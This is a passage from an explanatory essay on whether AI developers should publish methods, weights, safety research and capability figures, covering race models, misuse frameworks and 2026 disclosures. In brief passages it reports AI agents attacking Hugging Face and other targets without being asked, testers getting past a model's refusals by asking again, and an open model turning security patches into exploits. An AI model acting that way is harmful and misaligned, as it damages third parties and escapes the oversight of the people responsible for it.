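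These figures probably understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise for the public ones, and Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. A similar score also does not guarantee similar usefulness. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 only 130 days behind at its release, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used it for economically valuable work. They think the open models of mid-2026, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

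The leading developers now publish little about how they train their models, so the lags mostly reflect how quickly others catch up without a published method. They can give a rough idea of how much of its lead a developer would lose by publishing. If a follower normally takes four to six months to catch up, and would need three months for training even if it knew the method, publishing the method on the day of release would save it about one to three months. Publishing the method earlier, or publishing the weights, could save it much more.

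The leader's measured lead over open models is a few months, and the control method in Bostrom's hypothetical needed six. Even if the leader published nothing, that lead might be too short to finish the work, and another closed developer could be closer behind. This makes secrecy look less effective than Bostrom's argument suggests, but it also makes each remaining month more valuable.

A stricter publication policy would not stop followers from catching up in other ways. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through large-scale distillation and loopholes in US export controls on chips. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, so its account is not neutral. But the account fits Epoch AI's judgement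 that distillation helps followers more than copying methods does.

### Replies to the argument from closer competition

Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can find problems in an AI system only if they can examine it. But outsiders who examine it can also find ways to make it more capable, so openness helps safety only if their work is tilted towards it. Bostrom gives two reasons why it might be. Safety is harder to test than ability, so developers can more easily fool themselves about it, and a fresh view of safety is worth more. And outsiders who do not profit from the system may be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone.

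He admits that an unusually careful and altruistic developer could do better by keeping less careful people out. But most developers probably think they are unusually careful, so they should be suspicious of this excuse for secrecy.

Another reply is that openness prevents a small group from controlling advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, saying that if everyone had AI powers, no small set of people could have "AI superpower". Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he worries that many independent AI powers would find it harder to agree on limits, and that one of them might eventually release something nobody can defend against. He also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check, because they might all have the same flaw if their developers started from the same published code.

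Early openness does less harm because the results would have spread by the final stage anyway. But a developer that plans to become secretive later has not committed itself to sharing advanced AI, so it does little to prevent a monopoly. People who want openness mainly to spread power need it to last into the stage when Bostrom thinks openness is most dangerous.

Finally, a researcher may argue that rivals would soon find the result anyway. Other laboratories followed o1 quickly, which supports this argument, but it justifies publishing only if withholding the result would delay rivals too little to matter. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) add in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that if every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, the result comes out early even though each of them might have preferred to wait. They think researchers should ignore what others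 are about to publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Easier misuse

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with misuse, meaning deliberate harm, and asked whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. In 2019 many AI researchers had borrowed their answer from computer security, where experts commonly warn the maker of a flawed program before telling the public. OpenAI called its delay in releasing the largest GPT-2 model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer-security term. Its critics used the same comparison to argue for openness. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one observed that delays in computer security often last only about a month.

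Shevlane and Dafoe propose checking whether the comparison holds. For attackers, they ask:

- **Possession:** Could attackers discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another?
- **Use:** Would attackers read and understand the publication, and how much more money and expertise would they need before they could cause harm?
- **Transfer:** Could they turn defensive knowledge into a better attack, for example by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it?

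Publication helps defenders little if they already knew about the danger. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many people will then work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how much money and effort it takes to spread.

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the research but not skilled enough to have done it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new scientific insight mainly helps highly capable groups that had just missed it. Code helps less capable groups, because an expert could write it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train the model. A developer that has split its result into separate items can therefore ask who would be in the zone for each item.

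It is usually better to disclose software flaws, because attackers might well find them anyway and programmers can often patch them completely within weeks. Computers then install the patch automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The case against publishing is even clearer for nuclear research, since a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone protect themselves from one.

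Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI were more like the locks, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software patch can't fix.

Detection may help, but not always. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, which generates fake news articles, partly to detect such articles. They found that if someone first removed the articles the detector could recognise, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Even a good detector can be impractical. For example, a telephone company might have to listen to everyone's calls to catch fake voices.

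They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. Their framework leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so this does not mean that researchers should withhold all of those results. The framework also deals mainly with deliberate attacks, though they suggest extending it to careless users.

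By 2026 one of the main worries was that AI would attack software directly. The comparison with computer security should fit this case best, because defenders can write patches. But a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and the old argument for disclosure assumed that most users would install the patch before attackers could exploit the flaw. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

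AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. Once comparable weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, monitor what people do with them or ban a user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because users who have the weights can often undo it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

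Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Delangue is optimistic that a defence exists, while Papadatos worries about how long it takes to spread. Both could be right, in which case open models would help companies with good security staff and hurt those without.

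### Whether to publish safety research

Like Bostrom, most people who write about openness make an exception for safety techniques. A safety technique may not help a rival overtake its developer, and everyone is better off if a rival that does win has the technique. By this reasoning, a developer that expects to lose the race has even more reason to share its safety work.

*Openness Norms in AGI Development* applies two models from the philosophy of science to the question of whether competitors would share results voluntarily. In one, by Remco Heesen, scientists working on a long project can publish each stage for credit or keep it secret to get ahead on the next. They publish if early stages earn at least as much credit, relative to their difficulty, as later ones. That condition probably fails for advanced AI, where whoever completes the last step may get most of the reward, so the model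 gives no reason to expect sharing by default.

Michael Strevens instead imagines scientists signing a contract to share everything. Sharing raises each team's chance of success and, under his assumptions, doesn't change its chance of being first, like the publication that doubled both teams' chances in the example above. An AI developer that believes it is ahead would probably refuse to sign, because it would expect its rivals to gain more. A contract covering only safety research is more promising, because each developer could sign if it cared at least a little about safety and did not expect the exchange to affect its position in the race. But a developer that later found a safety technique with commercial value would be tempted to break the contract, so somebody would have to enforce it.

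Techniques that improve both safety and capability are common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers people would rate highly. Researchers intended it to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more capable models. A method that stops a model from gaming its tests makes it both safer and better at programming. Research into how a model works internally can suggest ways to make it more efficient.

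Laboratories may also keep safety research to themselves for worse reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post from 2025, calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A laboratory might want a reputation as the only safe one, or an advantage when regulation tightens. It might hide a technique that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. Or it might not want to draw attention to a problem it has not solved.

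There is fairly good evidence that some safety research stays internal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work and should do more to get it out. The evidence about why companies withhold research is weaker and mixed. Steven Adler, who had also left OpenAI, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that most of its research relevant to those risks was published, though he added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Two researchers at Anthropic described a policy of favouring publication but weighing it against the effort and other drawbacks. Google DeepMind had introduced an embargo on some generative AI papers, but the reported reasons were mostly commercial.

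According to the post, ordinary causes probably explain most of the unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and many small engineering improvements do not seem worth one. A laboratory may also have good reason to withhold a result, such as instructions for bypassing a released model's safeguards, which would help criminals immediately. Some researchers also worry that a future model could learn to misbehave from descriptions of misbehaving models in its training data, although that is a reason to filter the data as well as to keep results secret.

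When a laboratory withholds a safety technique, whatever its motive, other laboratories may release models that the technique would have made safer, and outside researchers have to guess which problems somebody has already solved. The post suggests that withholding could also help, because each laboratory would have to build its own safety team and would understand the techniques better. The harm seems to outweigh this benefit if the less careful laboratories don't build those teams.

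In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work on self-driving cars and found that companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". These companies have to demonstrate safety before they can sell much, so they may have a stronger reason to withhold safety knowledge than AI developers do today. But AI developers' incentive to withhold it will grow if regulators or customers begin to demand more safety.

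In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description of the agreement does not appear to include methods for making models safer, so a company could comply and still keep its best safety technique secret.

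## Whether revealing capabilities and plans makes a race safer

A developer that reveals how capable its systems are, or what it plans to do next, doesn't give its rivals technical knowledge they can use, but it may change how much risk they take. A rival that learns it is far behind may stop rushing because no shortcut would let it catch up, while one that learns it is only slightly behind may skip the last month of testing. Bostrom's mixed verdict on openness about capabilities drew partly on a mathematical model he had built with two colleagues.

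### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

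The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, that will rarely be enough to overtake a stronger team. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

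Armstrong and colleagues looked in three cases for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

**When no team knows any team's capability, including its own,** a team that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

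When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful.

**When every team knows every team's capability**, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least Δ lower, for an expected payoff of at most s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the runner-up would overtake the leader if s were any higher.

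In each case s stops at 1. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster, with D standing for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Disaster probability when µ is small | Disaster probability when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n+1)D), if µ < D | D^n/((n+1)µ^n) |
| Every capability | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)^(n+1)/(e(n+1)µ^n) |

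The most capable team wins in all three cases. The teams cut safety to gain an advantage over one another, but the cuts cancel out, so they only add risk.

### Worked examples

With two teams, the formulas give these risks:

| Enmity e | Importance of capability µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
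| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

In the first row, public knowledge is the most dangerous. Suppose both teams are strong, with capabilities of 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 1.8/2, or 0.9, because it expects to be ahead. If both know that they are level, they skip all precautions to avoid falling behind, and the winner's AI is certain to cause a disaster. Public knowledge helps when the gap is wide, since a leader more than 1 ahead can be completely safe, but this happens in only a quarter of races.

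In the second row, where capability matters less and the teams mind losing less, private knowledge becomes the most dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/1.5. Since x is at most 0.5, even the strongest possible team takes only a third of the available precautions. It can't tell whether it is well ahead. With public knowledge, the leader can see its lead, and it knows that the runner-up would rather accept a fairly safe defeat than win with a very dangerous AI.

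Lower enmity raises safety much more when capabilities are public. Halving enmity, e, from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader with a given capability gap can maintain, up to the maximum of 1. When each of two teams knows only its own capability, x, the same change raises safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

In the third row, enmity stays at the lower level but capability matters much more, and public knowledge is again worse. If capabilities are private, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance that every team is weak falls in proportion to 1/µ^n. If capabilities are public, a strong leader takes large risks whenever another team is close behind, and the chance of a rival being that close falls only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, private knowledge becomes safer once µ rises above about 1.67.

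In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Frontier developers can now use smaller training runs to predict much of what a larger one will achieve, so they know their own capabilities fairly well. Their choice is whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public.

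The number of teams and the enmity between them can matter more than what the teams know. In the first example, hiding both teams' capabilities lowers the risk from 0.42 to 0.33, while keeping them public and halving the enmity lowers it to 0.23. With five teams instead of two, the three risks rise to 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67, and it hardly matters whether capabilities are public. However, adding teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private and very important. If µ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because it becomes very unlikely that all the teams are weak.

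These comparisons favour disclosing goals and governance if this makes rivals less afraid of one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims, merging projects or sharing technology, and they note that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust. Sharing technology may reduce enmity, but it can also bring more teams to the frontier.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

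In the 2013 model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this assumption with an element of luck. They considered two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI. If k_i and k_j are the two states' scores, state i wins with probability

exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j))

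This is a logistic contest function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the function approaches the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states have more to gain from cutting corners when a small improvement will probably win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless there is no risk at all. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in one where luck alone decides the winner. In their simulations, risk rises sharply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 20.

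Two states that reveal their capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second outcome adds more danger than the first removes only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is the most dangerous case when m is above 6, and private knowledge is the most dangerous below that.

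This is because states in a close race react strongly to decisiveness (m). If two states are level, one that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points when m is 20, but only one point when m is 4. If both know they are level, they become much more careful as m falls. A state that knows only its own capability can't tell whether the race is close, so it becomes more careful more slowly. Once m is low enough, the race is riskier when states know only their own capabilities than when they also know each other's.

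The switch at 6 depends on the values Emery-Xu and colleagues chose for their example. By the 2013 formulas, private and public knowledge are almost equally dangerous at those values, with a risk of about 0.49 each, so a modest change in decisiveness could reverse which is more dangerous. Nobody has measured decisiveness, enmity or µ for AI, and without at least a rough idea of all three, the models can't show whether a particular disclosure is wise.

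Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when a technology is new and researchers are searching for anything that works, and high when developers are improving something they understand. In 2023 they put AI closer to the first case, warning against hype about language models and citing a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every job by 2060. AI in 2026 looks closer to the second. Developers improve similar systems every few months and increasingly use them to build the next ones, which could turn a small lead into a large one. But companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, so no single release has been decisive yet.

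### When losers can cause a disaster too

Both models at first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is a poor description of AI, because a developer that comes second also trains and runs powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore added a version in which overall safety is a weighted average:

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

Here γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 1, only the winner matters, as before. If it is 0.5, both states matter equally.

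Lowering γ makes the race more dangerous, whatever the states know. A state's precautions slow down only that state, but some of their benefit now goes to its rival if the rival wins. So both states take fewer precautions, just as people contribute too little to public goods. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts each state's safety level to 55% of what it was, unless the original level was capped at 1.

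Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of public knowledge with m at 5 and at 10. They also found that a highly decisive race in which the loser matters nearly as much as the winner can become almost as dangerous as possible even when enmity is low. This weakens the hope that friendlier relations alone would make an AI race safe.

In another extension, some states mind a disaster less than others. A careful state then takes fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing another careful one. A developer could therefore make a race safer by convincing others that it takes disasters seriously.

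### Time, lies and agreements

The basic models treat a race as a single choice of safety level by teams that have correct information. Real developers revisit that choice every few months and can change it as they learn more. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that decisiveness can rise during a race. They also describe a 2021 dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a wider performance gap makes a race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high. So a developer can't assume that a rival will become more cautious on learning that it is far behind, since a rival with high enmity may take more risks instead.

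The models fix in advance what each team knows, so they leave out a developer's ability to choose what to reveal and to lie. Actual developers are more likely to publish results that make them look strong, and competitors have to take that into account.

Finally, the models leave out agreements, even though agreements are one of the main reasons to disclose anything. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know that the leader is 0.3 ahead. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. If both promised to be completely safe, the leader would still win, but there would be no risk of disaster and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

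However, the runner-up could secretly cut its own safety to just under 0.7, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.7. Such an agreement therefore works only if each side can check on the other or punish cheating. If enmity were 1, the runner-up would gain nothing from the agreement. Knowing both capabilities would help the teams see what they could gain by agreeing, but it would also make the race more dangerous if they failed to agree.

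### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known race against an overestimated rival. American leaders did not know how far Germany had got and feared it would finish first. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, some stayed worried until after the first test.

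Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein had signed the letter that first urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of such a bomb seriously. In 1947, Newsweek reported him as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

The American bomb project casts doubt on this argument for public knowledge. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States still tested the bomb in July, although the Americans knew by then that they had no German rival. They were still at war with Japan and had already paid for most of the work. Information about Germany's progress might have mattered more in 1942, before the United States had committed itself, but Germany probably would not have supplied it during the war, and the Americans would have had little reason to believe it.

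The bomb is also an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether extra effort would produce a weapon. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States could forecast roughly when it would finish a bomb. It then greatly increased its spending on the project, to 0.4% of GDP by 1944.

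In the missile race of the 1950s, the misleading information came from the rival itself. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", because he wanted the United States to believe it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

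Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true strength. That is plausible for the years before 1961. However, the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered its mistake. As with the bomb, accurate information came too late to stop a programme that was already funded and under way. The missile race also fits the model imperfectly, because much of it involved building more of an existing weapon rather than being first to a new one.

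The missile race is also part of a larger comparison. Emery-Xu and colleagues sorted four historical examples by what rivals knew and how far apart they were, or believed they were:

| | Rivals close | Laggard far behind a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

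The space race is an example of public knowledge making close rivals hurry. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then rushed to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January 1958. By contrast, South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret, and its neighbours did not start a race.

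The pattern matches the theory, but it is weak evidence because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked the cases as illustrations. The cases are also not fully independent. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on an intercontinental missile in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, so Americans who feared a missile gap had more evidence than his word. A true demonstration of one capability had made a false claim about another easier to believe. AI developers could create the same confusion by publishing an impressive result and leaving rivals to guess how much else they could do.

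### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In September 2026, leading figures at two rival companies publicly called for slower progress. The first was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in his 6 September essay "An Alien Mind" that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the essay and the measurements OpenAI published with it. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI thought its rivals should have to publish such figures too.

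*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) appeared about a week later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

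Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment, though he did not want to halt training.

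The essay could help coordination because it revealed what Anthropic wanted. If every company would prefer to go slower but each thinks the others want to race, one of them has to be the first to say it would prefer to go slower. There were early signs that this worked. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

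The essay also gave competitors reasons to hurry. It confirmed that AI was beginning to speed up AI research at Anthropic and suggested that very dangerous capabilities might be less than a year away. A competitor that believed this could conclude that the race was about to become more decisive. Amodei could hardly have left this information out, because it was his main argument for slowing down.

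Karpf objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A leader does have an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. But in the worked example of an agreement, the runner-up also gained, though only 0.2 to the leader's 0.4, so a self-interested proposal can still be worth accepting. Karpf's objection supports having someone other than Anthropic set and check the terms more than it supports rejecting a slowdown.

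Enmity also differs from one rival to another, which neither basic model allows for. Amodei wants cooperation with China on safety, but he also says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he supports keeping export controls. An American competitor may find this reassuring, while a Chinese developer reading the same essay learns that Anthropic considers the developer's success a serious threat.

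The two calls did not visibly slow the companies down. Both released new flagship models in November. The essays may have had some effect, since the companies might otherwise have released the models even sooner, but a stated wish to go slower is much weaker evidence than a delayed product.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

OpenAI disclosed more precise information on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) published measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He admitted that the measurements gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

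The measurement works as follows. OpenAI gives the model a set of text that it kept out of training and records the probability that the model assigns to each actual next token, or piece of text. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | preceding text)

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss. Lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

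Aubard (2026) reports in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

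Competitors could learn a good deal from these numbers:

- Pretraining still produces large gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare support for this from a closed laboratory. A company that had begun to doubt it now has a reason to spend more on large training runs.
- OpenAI's pretraining had been nearly stuck for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most of the progress between them came from later stages of training.
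- The next threshold may be close. At 0.156 a year, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, though this extrapolates from under a year of fast progress.

Outsiders also inferred a lot from the 13 figures by combining them with what they already knew. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong matched the sudden improvement to a model that OpenAI's president had described as two years of research coming together at once. gw guessed that OpenAI had five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for a large training run of three or four months. On this reading, which gw does not claim is certain, OpenAI fixed some old problems and then quickly used computing power that it already had. If that is right, the recent pace may not last, and competitors have less to fear than the curve suggests.

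Pachocki accepted these drawbacks because he wanted laboratories to use the measure to set limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, in which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. This would change the incentives in the race models, because a laboratory that reached the limit early would have to wait there and so would gain little by skipping safety work on the way.

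The first result was that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve on 4 December, 12 days after Pachocki's essay, and said that he was "responding in kind". Neither race model includes a developer answering a rival's disclosure with a similar one. The exchange is good evidence that one company's strategic disclosure can prompt another's, at least when both have already called for a slowdown, but it leaves open whether they will also match each other's restraint.

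Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's concerns. Laboratories that could not improve pretraining would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

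OpenAI's experience in August suggests that this concern is realistic. The company moved its Astra models into more secure environments because they might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web reports that the computing power assigned to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the reduction. A limit on pretraining could similarly shift researchers across the industry to other kinds of progress, unless those were limited too.

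Making the figures useful for coordination also conflicts with keeping them harmless. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and companies split text into tokens in different ways, so a loss of 0.76 at one company is not comparable to 0.76 at another. Each can see how fast the other is improving but not exactly how far ahead it is. In the race models, knowing the exact gap makes close rivals abandon safety, so the present figures are probably less dangerous than comparable ones would be. But a common limit requires comparable figures, so laboratories that adopt one will have to reveal the gap as well. It would be safer to agree on the limit before revealing the gap.

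## Why complete openness and complete secrecy are both criticised

Judging each item separately is slow, and the race models leave many of the answers uncertain. A developer could avoid this work by adopting one rule for everything. Bostrom described the open version as publishing freely about algorithms and ideas and releasing all relevant source code as promptly as possible. Under the closed version, the developer keeps every result inside the organisation unless somebody makes a case for releasing it.

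### The case for openness

In May 2015, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman wrote to fellow founder Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing advanced AI, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In a 2023 tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk said he had meant OpenAI to be open source and a "counterweight to Google".

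Musk argued publicly in 2015 that no small group could dominate if everyone had AI. His argument is strongest as a point about trust. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might be careful and well-meaning, but nobody could stop it if it changed. The protection that wide access offers doesn't depend on anyone's good character. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute still considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models.

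Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, adds a privacy argument for open models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to an American company. The company can read them, a government can ask for them, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs an open model on her own computer, nobody else sees what she types and nobody can close her account.

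Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants that activists need. Larger models need better hardware. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. That is little hardware for a model of its size, but more than most dissidents are likely to own.

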